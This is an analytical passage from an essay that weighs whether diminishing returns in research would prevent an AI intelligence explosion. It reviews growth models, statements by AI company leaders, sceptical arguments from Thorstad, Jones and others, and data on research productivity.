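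Forethought's best guess for r with fixed hardware is about 0.5 to 2, a range that includes both outcomes. It lowered an earlier guess of 1 to 4 because researchers may need more and more computing power for experiments. It concludes that an explosion is "at least decently likely", which is about the strongest claim the range supports.

### Retraining and the end of the explosion

Training a new system from scratch can take months, and the loop can't go faster than its slowest necessary step. Forethought suggests that researchers might improve systems without full retraining, such as by using better prompts, short additional training or better tools. They could also use some of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. If training became 30 times as efficient, a developer could make the next run a third as long and still have a tenfold gain left for a larger system. Forethought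 concludes that retraining would probably delay an explosion without preventing it, but acknowledges that the faster methods might not work well enough and that shortening each run could use up too much of the gain.

The explosion also has to end. For a fixed amount of hardware there is presumably a best possible program, and once it is found, r is zero because more research brings no further progress. Acceleration stops earlier, when r falls below 1. Forethought sees no reason to expect the limit to be just above the first systems that can automate AI research. Like Chalmers, it doubts that humans are close to the upper limit of intelligence. Training the first systems that automate AI research will also probably take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests a lot of room for improvement.

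These are good reasons to think the limit is some way off, but they don't show that r would stay above 1 for most of the way there. Suppose software could still improve a millionfold, or about 20 doublings, and r fell steadily from 1.5 to zero over that distance. It would fall below 1 after about seven doublings, so progress would accelerate through the first hundredfold improvement and slow down over the remaining ten-thousandfold.

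### The time for one round of feedback

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a later Forethought paper, Ord argues that the infinite growth in these models is much harder to get than their equations imply. The standard equations leave out what he calls the generation time, the time for one trip round the feedback loop, even though each new system takes time to design, train and deploy before it can contribute.

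As in Bostrom's model, growth can become infinite only if the rounds shrink fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Rounds that last 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on all fit into one year. But if they last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total length has no limit, so only finitely many fit before any given date. Ord shows that bigger gains per round can't make up for rounds that shrink too slowly.

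Forethought's plan for shorter training runs would meet this requirement in theory. If the first run takes two months and each is a third as long as the last, an endless series of runs would take three months in total. But the fifteenth run would have to last about one second, and Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops already take only seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the instructions and tools around it, but he expects them to run out of improvements quickly because they change so little of the process. Improving pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

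If each generation takes some minimum time, growth can't become infinite in a finite time, but it may still be unmanageable. In Forethought's accelerating example, infinitely many doublings of software efficiency fit into eight months. If each generation instead brings one doubling and can't take less than half a month, software is 256 times as efficient as at the start after eight months, and about 65,000 times as efficient after a year. Ord describes a similar path, in which growth accelerates while the generations get shorter, continues exponentially once they can't, and finally levels off. He adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up would be dangerous, because it would bring a decade of human-only progress every year.

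This objection only slightly weakens the case that growth can outpace diminishing returns, because none of these authors needs output to become infinite. Roodman had already written in his account for Open Philanthropy that "time lags forestall infinities", though output could still become enormous. The objection matters more for how long acceleration could last, which depends on both r and how far the rounds can shrink.

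Ord also argues that whether growth would run to infinity depends on returns at every later level. Finding r above 1 over a few years is therefore some evidence for an explosion but can't confirm one, and finding r below 1 can't rule one out without strong assumptions about how returns change.

It is also unclear what an explosion in efficiency would produce. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' 2026 model of automated research measures progress by how efficiently AI can do a human researcher's work. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion", because it multiplies researchers without making any of them more intelligent. He regards this as a lower bound, since the same researchers could also work on making AI more capable. But he doubts that current methods could master tasks with no clear way to score an answer, even with unlimited computing. If AI research includes many such tasks, a doubling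 of efficiency would add less to research effort than these models assume.

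## AI company leaders: costs rise steeply and progress still speeds up

The people who build the most advanced AI systems mostly write essays, not growth models, and their claims about returns are less precise than Forethought's or Ord's. They can see their companies' unpublished results, but they also have money at stake. Most of them accept that some kind of diminishing returns applies to AI but expect progress to stay fast or speed up, for different reasons.

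Only some AI company leaders call this a singularity. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, titled his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, uses the word in his newsletter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used it in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) for a view he rejects. Others prefer "intelligence explosion" or "recursive self-improvement".

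### Altman: ten times the resources for each step

In *Three Observations*, a February 2025 blog post, Altman wrote that a model's intelligence grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources used to build and run it, mainly data and compute. Each tenfold increase in resources would then add the same amount of intelligence, as in Thorstad's examples of chess and weather prediction.

Altman bases the claim on scaling laws, which researchers have found to hold over many orders of magnitude. But those laws usually predict a model's error, which falls by a fixed percentage with each tenfold increase in compute. Intelligence grows as the logarithm of resources only if each of those reductions counts as an equal step in intelligence. That is a reasonable convention, but a different scale would give a different formula.

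Altman's second observation is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. His example is the price per token (a small piece of text) of OpenAI's models, which fell about 150-fold between early 2023 and mid-2024. If the cost of every level fell tenfold a year, including levels nobody has reached yet, a constant budget would buy one more unit of intelligence each year, so progress would be steady rather than accelerating. That assumption goes beyond Altman's claim, because a drop in the cost of using existing systems does not necessarily make the next system cheaper to build.

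His third observation is that the value of each equal step in intelligence grows "super-exponentially". He uses this to explain why investment would continue despite steep costs. The table compares two invented cases. In one, each unit of intelligence triples the value of AI. In the other, the first unit triples it, the second multiplies it by six, the third by twelve, and so on.

| Units added | Cost | Value, tripling each time | Value per dollar | Value, with a rising multiplier | Value per dollar |
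|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 100 | 9 | 0.09 | 18 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 27 | 0.03 | 216 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 81 | 0.01 | 5,184 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 243 | 0.002 | 248,832 | 2.49 |

In the first case, the investment gets worse at every step even though value grows exponentially with intelligence. With a rising multiplier, it gets worse at first, then recovers once another unit of intelligence multiplies value by more than ten. So Altman is right that super-exponential value would eventually justify exponentially growing costs. But he gives no data on value, and the early steps could lose a lot of money. He says only that he sees no reason for the growth in investment to stop "in the near future", and that the effects will be significant if all three observations continue to hold.

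*The Gentle Singularity*, from June 2025, focuses more on feedback. Altman describes AI's help with AI research as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also says that revenue from AI pays for more data centres, and that robots may soon build other robots and chip factories. He thinks the hardest scientific insights are already behind us and "will take us very far", which implies that current methods have plenty of room left. But he admits that nobody knows how far beyond human intelligence AI can go.

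Altman describes the singularity as "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind from any point on it. A steady exponential has this property, so the picture is close to Kurzweil's. But Altman also imagines AI doing a decade of research in a month, a 120-fold speed-up that is much more like Good's explosion, and he does not explain how the curve would stay smooth through that. He also expects the cost of intelligence to fall close to the cost of electricity. The tenfold yearly drops would then have to end, unless AI kept needing less electricity for the same work.

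OpenAI needs investors to believe much of this. In a September 2025 post about building a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, Altman called increasing compute "the literal key to increasing revenue". *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* (2025), published in a newsletter that favours faster economic growth, calls him "hardly a disinterested observer".

### Aschenbrenner: harder ideas, many more researchers

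Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, answered the objection that ideas get harder to find more directly in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought AI could plausibly match human researchers by 2027. In his model, 100 million automated researchers, each working a hundred times as fast as a person, compress a decade of progress in algorithms into about a year, making AI at least 100,000 times as efficient. He accepted that ideas may get harder to find, but thought the number and speed of the researchers would make up for it.

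The growth law indicates roughly when that would be true. Suppose software had been improving 100,000-fold per decade, and automation then raises research effort a millionfold in one step, after which effort stays constant. Let λ be 0.5. If β is also 0.5, the next 100,000-fold improvement takes about seven months. If β is 1, the first year still brings roughly a thousandfold improvement, equal to six years of progress at the old rate, but the full 100,000-fold improvement takes 87 years.

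The sheer number of researchers could therefore produce a dramatic year even with r at 0.5, but progress would then slow sharply. Aschenbrenner's reply therefore supports a short burst better than a long explosion. It also depends on the researchers having enough compute for their experiments. If a chip shortage limited the increase in useful effort to a thousandfold, the 100,000-fold improvement would take 17 years even with β at 0.5. Aschenbrenner expects companies to be building enormous computing clusters at the same time, and better researchers to get more out of each experiment.

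He is much less optimistic about progress without automated researchers. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, an outline on the Effective Altruism Forum, he thinks several sources of progress will weaken after this decade. Spending on AI cannot keep rising so fast and may then grow only about as fast as the economy, around 2 percent a year. Chip designers can switch to specialised processors and less precise arithmetic only once. By the end of the decade, much of the world's best technical talent will probably be working on AI and will have made many of the easier discoveries.

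If Altman's logarithm is right, spending that grows 2 percent a year would add less than one unit of intelligence in a century, because it takes 116 years to grow tenfold. On Aschenbrenner's account, rapid progress after this decade therefore depends heavily on AI taking over the research. He also had a financial interest in persuading people that AI would do so. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that he founded an investment fund for advanced AI and launched it alongside the essay.

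### Amodei: what more intelligence can buy

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei asks what would happen in the five to ten years after companies could run millions of copies of an AI more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He rejects the idea of a singularity that transforms the world in seconds or days, and also the opposite view that such a system would add very little because data or social factors limit progress.

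He proposes to measure the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon. His comparison is an air force that needs both planes and pilots, where hiring more pilots does little good once the planes run out. He lists five things that could become scarce in the same way:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals take time to grow, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.
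- Data may be missing. Particle physicists already have more theories than their accelerators can test.
- Some systems are too chaotic to predict much further ahead, however intelligent the forecaster.
- Laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people slow things down, as they do in clinical trials.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, for example on how densely engineers can pack computation.

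This fits the standard definition of diminishing returns. Amodei expects AI to get around many of these limits over time. For instance, it might develop experiments on cells in a dish to replace those on live animals.

He does not think biology is running out of discoveries, and believes hundreds of major ones like the gene-editing method CRISPR remain to be made. He estimates that about one such technique a year drives more than half of the field's progress, and that many more talented researchers could raise that rate at least tenfold. As evidence, he says that the same few people often make several of these discoveries. He also notes that biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to use it for general gene editing.

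The delay over CRISPR is a good reason to think that insight was scarce in that case. It's harder to know how typical the case was, because successful ideas look more obvious afterwards and Amodei doesn't count the promising ideas that failed. But running out of ideas may not be a serious problem over the period he has in mind. If there are 200 techniques left to discover and AI finds ten a year, they will last twenty years.

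In a footnote, Amodei says AI will probably help to build better AI, but that the effect will be "smaller than you might imagine" because of the limits on his list. In *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one commenter objected that he seemed to assume, without giving a reason, that AI would stay only slightly smarter than the smartest people. The footnote partly answers this, since Amodei expects there that AI will keep getting smarter quickly while its effect on the world levels off. But a far more intelligent system might also get around the limits far sooner, and the footnote gives no estimate of that.

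By January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei was placing more emphasis on the feedback loop in which AI helps build its successors. In passages quoted in Glenn Lockwood's *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, he describes a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's abilities and says that AI may be only one or two years from building its successor by itself. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, thinks this reinterprets scaling laws much as people reinterpreted Moore's law so that it would still hold. In his view, the individual steps are irregular, and the trend looks smooth only from a distance.

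In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. This clearly differs in emphasis from the footnote but doesn't quite contradict it. Most of the limits he listed in 2024 apply to laboratories, patients and governments. Fewer of those limits slow AI research, because it takes place largely on computers.

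### Curves that have not bent

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes three possible futures, and in the first, the company's exponential trends stall. They may turn out to be S-curves, and AI may already be near the point where "returns to scale diminish". Anthropic suggests good research judgement might not come from more compute and data. In that case, developers would need a new idea, such as a replacement for the transformer, the neural-network design behind all of today's leading models. Chip production or the electricity supply might also hold progress back.

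Anthropic includes this scenario "for completeness" but considers it unlikely, because every ability it can measure has followed the same curve without flattening. This is fairly weak evidence, because an S-curve looks much the same before it levels off. The companies have also been spending much more each year, which can keep the curve from flattening even as the return on each dollar falls.

Anthropic has a better argument, which is that major ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and in between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks and fix it. AI systems are already good at this, according to the company's own measurements. Even if they never learn to choose research directions well, Anthropic expects "compounding acceleration", with people spending their time on that small share of the work.

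If setting directions is 5 percent of the work and AI does the rest instantly, research goes at most twenty times as fast. For progress to keep "compounding" beyond that, people would have to set directions faster or hand over part of that job too. Anthropic also says that experiments still require compute and that human review of code could become the bottleneck.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), treats compute as the main factor. He says OpenAI saw "consistent returns to scaling" in several projects around 2017 and organised its research around them. He also writes that current AI is in line with Kurzweil's predictions from the end of the twentieth century. Based on internal results that outsiders can't check, he strongly expects that the recent speed of progress "could be sustained into recursive self-improvement". Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI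 says people still set its research priorities.

Pachocki sees new algorithms largely as discoveries made on the way to larger computers, and says that algorithmic progress tends to go together with access to compute. If access to compute causes that progress, a fixed stock of chips would slow the discovery of better algorithms, which weakens the case for an explosion driven by software alone. The correlation could also arise because the companies with the most chips hire the best researchers. Pachocki's own forecast doesn't rely on software alone, since he expects AI to improve hardware as well. Chan and colleagues are more cautious and treat an intelligence explosion as a possibility.

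### Calls to slow down

By late 2026 both companies were publishing proposals to slow progress. Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards, and he expects a lack of confidence in monitoring AI to increasingly hold back progress. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Amodei evidently does not expect diminishing returns alone to reliably prevent this. He still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable.

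Anthropic has a commercial interest here too. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that the company has confidentially filed draft papers for a possible public share sale. Investors might pay more for a company whose product they believe is about to improve itself. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's June proposal for a coordinated slowdown was genuine, and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. But binding speed limits would restrict Anthropic's own research, so the proposal is not simply advertising. We can't tell from either motive whether returns will hold up, and the companies' confidence can't replace published measurements of how much research each improvement takes.

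## Sceptics: why returns should keep falling

Sceptics have argued for decades that progress towards a singularity should slow down, even if it has looked steady so far. Thorstad makes the most detailed case, giving five reasons: a claim as strong as the singularity hypothesis needs strong evidence, good ideas get harder to find, bottlenecks hold up the rest of the process, physics and resources set limits, and intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He concludes that an intelligence explosion remains possible, but that its defenders bear the burden of proof and have not met it.

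### How unusual the claim is

Thorstad calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low probability before anyone looks at the evidence. Suppose someone initially gives an intelligence explosion a 1 percent chance. If they then find evidence that is ten times as likely to appear when an explosion is coming as when it isn't, the chance rises to only about 9 percent. Raising it to 50 percent would take evidence that is 99 times as likely.

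The initial probability one gives the singularity claim depends on what one compares it with. Thorstad compares it with other cases of rapid growth, which often level off. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and he cites a projection that it will flatten at around 11 billion by 2100. In the comments on *Summary*, an online outline of his paper, one reader compared the claim instead with world output, whose growth rate Roodman found had risen over the very long run. Further acceleration would then continue an old pattern. But Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that American growth has stayed at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. The old pattern is therefore not a strong reason to demand less evidence.

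The claim is also less extraordinary if the explosion can be short. Thorstad says most defenders mean a machine several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Two authors he cites set the minimum at two to three orders of magnitude, or about seven to ten doublings. Another reader of *Summary* asked why growth would have to last more than a few days. Someone, apparently Thorstad, answered that acceleration that soon stops ends like population growth since 1800, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. The reader thought the break would come as soon as people were no longer the smartest agents. They disagree mainly about what counts as a singularity, but the number of doublings also determines how much harder the research becomes.

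### Harder problems, whoever works on them

Good and Yudkowsky expected machines to be better researchers than people. Thorstad replies that running out of easy discoveries is "a feature of problems, not agents". In his fishing example, a better angler catches more fish per hour, but each catch leaves fewer easy-to-catch fish in the pond. Likewise, any sensible researcher, human or machine, soon makes most of the easiest discoveries.

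He allows that machines should cope much better than people with one cause of the slowdown in human research, the growing amount researchers have to learn before they can add anything. He expects the rest of the slowdown to remain, and thinks even a slow decline in research productivity would seriously slow progress over many rounds of self-improvement.

That depends on how many rounds there are. Suppose each doubling of intelligence takes 15 percent more research than the last. The fiftieth doubling takes over 900 times as much research as the first, but the tenth takes only 3.5 times as much, and ten doublings already make a thousandfold gain. A slow decline would therefore do little to prevent the kind of singularity Thorstad describes. His argument works only if the decline is steep, and we can't infer from the fishing example how steep it is for AI.

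None of this limits how much research machines could do, and growth modellers object on that ground. Harris (2024) outlined the paper for the Effective Altruism Forum in *Summary*. In the comments, Jaime Sevilla, director of the research organisation Epoch AI, cited Erdil and Besiroglu's result that growth can still accelerate if the economy can turn its output into AI workers.

Thorstad replied in the comments on Harris's summary that he had never called diminishing returns decisive. He said that a modeller can always overcome them by strengthening the other growth assumptions, and that he wanted a good argument for those assumptions. He added that his paper was about a technological singularity, not an economic one, and that economists were mostly sceptical about the economic version. Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, saw no real distinction between the two, since economists generally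 believe that new technology is the main cause of long-term growth. Harris thought they were different because AI that can do most people's jobs might speed up the economy a great deal without being clever enough to overpower everyone.

Thorstad's first answer is right, because the models show that growth can accelerate when ideas get harder to find, not that it will. His distinction between the two singularities is a less convincing defence, because Forethought applies much the same equations to AI research itself, where the output is better AI rather than a larger economy. However, these models mostly predict more research labour, and they don't show that any one machine would become a thousand times as intelligent.

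*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the disagreement in one equation:

dx/dt = b · f(x) · e^Φ

Here x is the level of AI capability and b is a baseline speed of research. f(x) is the productivity of direct research at that level, which falls if problems get harder. Φ is the feedback from capability that AI reached a little earlier. Thorstad's point about the pond concerns f, while proponents mostly talk about Φ. If one step forward makes research 10 percent less productive, feedback has to make researchers about 11 percent more productive to keep the same pace.

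The speed of progress therefore doesn't show whether the process can sustain itself. A company can speed up research by spending more, which raises b, even if feedback from AI is weak. So we can't infer an explosion from smooth curves, or rule one out because progress is slow.

Other defenders have responded with a more modest claim. *Rebooting the singularity*, by Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author, distinguishes a strong singularity hypothesis from a weak one. It argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend, though it also offers a model of when the strong version would hold. In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an Into AI Safety podcast recorded in October 2025, Thorstad complained about people who retreat to a "weak" hypothesis in which growth need not accelerate, which he called an entirely different claim that needs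 its own discussion. He acknowledged that some critics had built rival models, but said he more often got other kinds of response.

### When one step stays slow

Thorstad takes his argument about bottlenecks from a 2019 chapter by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. The arithmetic is the same as for Yudkowsky's slow experiments. If a machine instantly does 90 hours of a 100-hour job, the whole job runs only ten times as fast. If it does those 90 hours ten times as fast, the whole job runs 5.3 times as fast. Thorstad applies this to the parts of an algorithm, although the speedup depends on the share of time each part takes, not the number of parts.

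He gives two reasons to expect some steps to stay slow. Computer scientists have worked on search methods and neural networks for a long time, so there may not be much left to gain. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times as efficient overnight.

Several commenters on Harris's summary thought this conclusion was too strong. One asked why bottlenecks had not prevented superhuman performance at chess and Go, and argued that intelligent systems look for ways around obstacles. Another said that the inputs to AI can partly replace one another. Developers who run short of data can use extra compute to generate more, or look for algorithms that need less. These replies show that a bottleneck need not be permanent, but not how quickly developers can get round one, which determines whether an explosion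 is fast.

The tenfold limit depends on two assumptions, which are easier to see in the model of the economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). In this model, output comes from many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. Suppose all tasks matter equally, and AI makes nine-tenths of them infinitely productive while the rest stay as productive as before. The table shows how much total output rises.

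| σ | Workers stay where they are | Workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.2 times | 22 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.8 | 10,000 times | 100,000 times |

Thorstad's tenfold limit and Erdil and Besiroglu's more optimistic hundredfold gain from automating 90 percent of tasks can come from the same model, with σ = 0.5. The tenfold limit corresponds to no freed workers moving to the remaining tasks, and the hundredfold gain to all of them moving. More people can help if the remaining task is checking code, but not if it is waiting for cells to grow, in which case the lower figure is more realistic.

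Ord thinks even a tenfold speed-up would be dangerous, and the limit on the speed-up rises if AI later learns to do some of the remaining tasks. Automating 99 percent of the job makes it a hundred times as fast, so whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly AI learns to do the last few.

### Weak links in the economy

Charles Jones now calls these bottlenecks "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he notes that with a desktop computer, we each have 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet we are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. With σ = 0.5, unlimited output of a task that makes up 2 percent of the economy would raise total output by only about 2 percent.

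Jones thinks it is distinctly possible that AI will speed up growth, but he expects the large gains only after AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post about the essay, states the conclusion in its title.

Jones and Tonetti try to estimate how long the wait might be. They first measure how much automation contributed to American growth since 1950. Machines improved at least five percentage points a year faster than people did, so the economy gained mainly by switching more tasks from people to machines. In a later version of the paper, they calculate that if automation had stopped at its 1950 level, 87 percent of productivity growth in private business up to 2023 would not have happened.

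They then simulate the future with a model in which research and ordinary production both become more automated. Growth accelerates for at least 75 years and eventually exceeds 5 percent a year in every scenario. But by 2040 output is only 4 percent higher than it would have been without the acceleration, and by 2060 only 19 percent. The extra growth averages about 0.2 percentage points a year in the first twenty years and 0.7 in the next twenty.

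Jones and Tonetti also consider three endings. In one, machines eventually do everything and income becomes infinite at a finite date. In another, a few tasks always need people, so growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve. The third lies between these two. All three look very similar for the first 75 years, so the model gives sceptics good support on timing but very little on whether growth would ever explode.

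The numbers are also provisional. The authors mark their January 2026 draft "very preliminary", and they measured how much of each sector was automated by asking ChatGPT, which they call the weak link in their results. In that draft, freezing automation in 1950 removed "essentially all" of later productivity growth, but in the later version it removed 87 percent. A webinar summary from Princeton (2026) attributes about half of past economic growth to automation.

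Critics of Jones mostly dispute how fast automation will spread. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor says that growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, but he expects at least 30 percent by then because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones allows. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes weak links.

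Jones and Tonetti fit their model to the past seventy years, when each machine replaced people in a fairly narrow set of tasks. If one AI system could learn most of the remaining tasks within a few years, that record would be a poor guide to the speed of automation. But weak links would still limit the gains until the last important tasks were automated, and those are likely to be the hardest.

### Ceilings that nobody can see from below

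Thorstad's argument about physical limits starts with computer chips. Packing more transistors into a circuit means pushing more energy through it, and today's circuits can take only so much before they overheat. New chip factories also cost billions of dollars. Thorstad accepts that new methods can sometimes get around such limits, but expects growth to slow while people search for those methods. A reader of *Summary* asked whether energy use had risen faster than computation, which would be a much more serious problem, and said that it had not. A chip can use more power than its predecessor and still need far less energy for each calculation.

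The physicist Theodore Modis argues more generally, mainly against Kurzweil, that growth reaches a ceiling. According to a Stanford student project, *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth*, he argues in his article *The Singularity Myth* that growth that looks exponential at first usually turns out to follow an S-curve. His examples include world population and oil production. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that he also criticised Kurzweil's evidence for lacking scientific rigour.

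Kurzweil answered that a new S-curve would begin as the old one flattened. Oil production in the United States illustrates this. It peaked in 1970 and fell for most of the next four decades, then passed the old record in 2018 because companies had learned to extract oil from shale. Population supports Modis's case better, since nothing has restarted its growth.

Modis is right that early data can't rule out a ceiling, but the ceiling can't be located from those data either. Suppose a technology doubles every year. If its ceiling is a thousand times the present level, it will reach half that ceiling in about ten years. If the ceiling is a million times the present level, it will take about twenty. The two curves look almost identical today. A sceptic who expects an early slowdown therefore needs independent evidence about the limit, just as Kurzweil needs evidence about the next technology.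 However, even a ceiling a thousand times higher would delay the slowdown by only about ten years.

### Intelligence that lags behind its inputs

Transistor counts on the best chips rose 33-millionfold between 1972 and 2022. Thorstad points out that if intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent, which few people would believe. If intelligence instead follows the pattern he finds in chess and weather forecasting, each tenfold increase in compute adds one unit. Doubling intelligence from 1 unit to 2 then takes ten times the compute, doubling it to 4 takes a further hundredfold increase, and doubling it to 8 takes a further ten-thousandfold increase. Exponential growth in intelligence would therefore need compute to grow much faster than exponentially.

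He adds that the power laws in deep learning also yield less than the proportional gains Chalmers assumes. As in Bostrom's case, running more copies of the same system might make up for the shortfall.

In a discussion of *Rebooting the singularity* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic objected that two copies of an AI are not like two researchers, because copies bring no new ideas, training or background. The author who had posted the paper replied that copies of a talented engineer called Ava would start out identical but could retrain and work on different problems. The author also argued that a company hiring real people would face diminishing returns too, because it would have to accept less and less talented applicants. The critic agreed that a few copies of Ava would be nearly as useful as she was, but thought a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots.

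The author and the critic disagree about λ, the return to added effort in the growth law. With β at 0.5, a λ of 0.9 gives an r of 1.8, well into the accelerating range, while a λ of 0.4 gives an r of 0.8, where progress slows. Neither side had measurements of how much a thousand copies achieve compared with one. The author's case seems stronger for work that splits into separate experiments. The critic's seems stronger for finding a new direction, because many similar minds may overlook the same idea.

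In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh objects that the singularity argument typically assumes each generation improves by a roughly constant factor. He says most AI systems so far had instead made quick early gains and then run into great difficulty. If each improvement is half the size of the last, he says, a system can improve itself forever without ever more than doubling its intelligence.

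This resembles Chalmers's example of halving gains, except that Walsh's doubling assumes a first improvement of 50 percent. If each improvement were nine-tenths the size of the last, the same first improvement would lead to a total six times the starting level. Walsh does not estimate how fast the gains would really shrink.

Walsh also thinks the problems may get harder faster than the systems get better, which is Allen and Greaves's complexity brake. Even *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a reply to Walsh, says that "the law of diminishing returns quickly sets in" once the easy improvements have gone. Walsh's other objection is that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it. A chess program that beats every human may be useless at writing better chess programs. This objection applied to nearly all AI systems in 2016, but it is weaker against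 systems that write software, including the software used to develop AI.

### Science as a self-improving system

Jonathan Huebner and François Chollet tried to test the idea of self-improvement against the history of science and technology. Huebner, a physicist working for the US Navy, published *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* in 2005. He counted important innovations in a published chronology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. He found that this rate peaked in 1873 and that American patents per head peaked in the early twentieth century.

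The futurist John Smart replied in the same journal that innovation increasingly happens inside machines and industrial processes, where the people who compile such lists may not notice it. A chronology also depends on its editors' judgement, and recent inventions have had less time to prove important. Dividing by world population is also a problem, because most of the people added since 1873 had little chance to do research.

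Even if Huebner's counts are right, they don't show that innovation slowed overall. World population more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2005, so the rate of innovation per person could have halved while the total more than doubled. The counts also don't measure research productivity, which would require dividing by the number of researchers.

Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* that science already improves itself. Physics research led to lasers, which made new physics experiments possible, and computers and the internet help researchers in every field. Yet he thought physics had advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, even though the number of researchers doubled every 15 to 20 years. He blamed harder problems, longer training and the difficulty of coordinating larger fields.

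On these figures, a researcher in 2000 achieved between a sixth and a tenth as much as a researcher in 1950. That is a severe decline, if Chollet is right about how much science progressed in each half-century. But it doesn't show whether machines could escape the pattern. In the growth law, research effort that grows at a steady rate eventually produces steady progress, whether r is 0.8 or 1.2. The number of scientists grew mainly because countries became larger and richer and educated more people, and a discovery in physics did not immediately create more physicists. An AI that improves AI might immediately add to the research effort, and the history of science contains no good example of a discovery doing that.

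Yudkowsky's earlier work contains a general reply to Chollet, that science improved scientists' tools but not their brains. He also answered Chollet directly within weeks, and one of his examples was AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed centuries of human knowledge of Go after about three days of playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can learn faster than a human community. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the program could test each change almost immediately. Its rating also rose much more slowly after the first few days, as Chollet would expect.

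In 2025 Chollet shortened his estimate of the time until human-level AI from about ten years to about five. The new estimate does not by itself contradict his 2017 argument, which was about how quickly such systems could improve themselves rather than when they would arrive.

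## Evidence from chips and from science

Chollet's comparison of two half-centuries of physics rests on his own impression of how much physicists achieved. Economists have made similar comparisons where progress is easier to measure, as with computer chips and crop yields. Most find that technology kept improving at a fairly steady percentage rate while the research behind it grew many times larger. They disagree about whether this means research became less productive.

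### Eighteen times as many researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures research productivity by dividing a technology's yearly growth rate by the number of "effective" researchers working on it. That number is total research spending divided by a researcher's wage, because budgets also pay for equipment. Clancy gives an example in an OECD essay of the same name. An industry that spends $20 million when scientists earn $20,000 has 1,000 effective researchers. If it spends $80 million fifty years later, when scientists earn $80,000, it still has 1,000. Its research productivity is unchanged if the technology still grows by the same percentage each year.

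Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 percent a year for decades. Between 1971 and 2014 the effective number of researchers behind that growth rose eighteenfold, so research productivity fell by about 7 percent a year and halved roughly every ten years.

*Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, a 2025 essay in Asterisk, summarises the paper's other results but disputes its interpretation. Yields of major American crops grew by about 1.5 percent a year between 1969 and 2009, while research on them grew by a factor of 6 to 24, depending on the crop. Across the American economy, research effort has grown about twentyfold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed.

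Both sides can use these figures. Chips kept improving at the same rate for four decades even though each doubling was harder than the last, so diminishing returns did not stop progress. But companies had to keep hiring more researchers to sustain that rate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites the eighteenfold rise as evidence that research gets harder, then argues that automated research could increase output by far more than the growing difficulty reduces it. It adds that nobody yet knows whether AI research is already slowing in this way.

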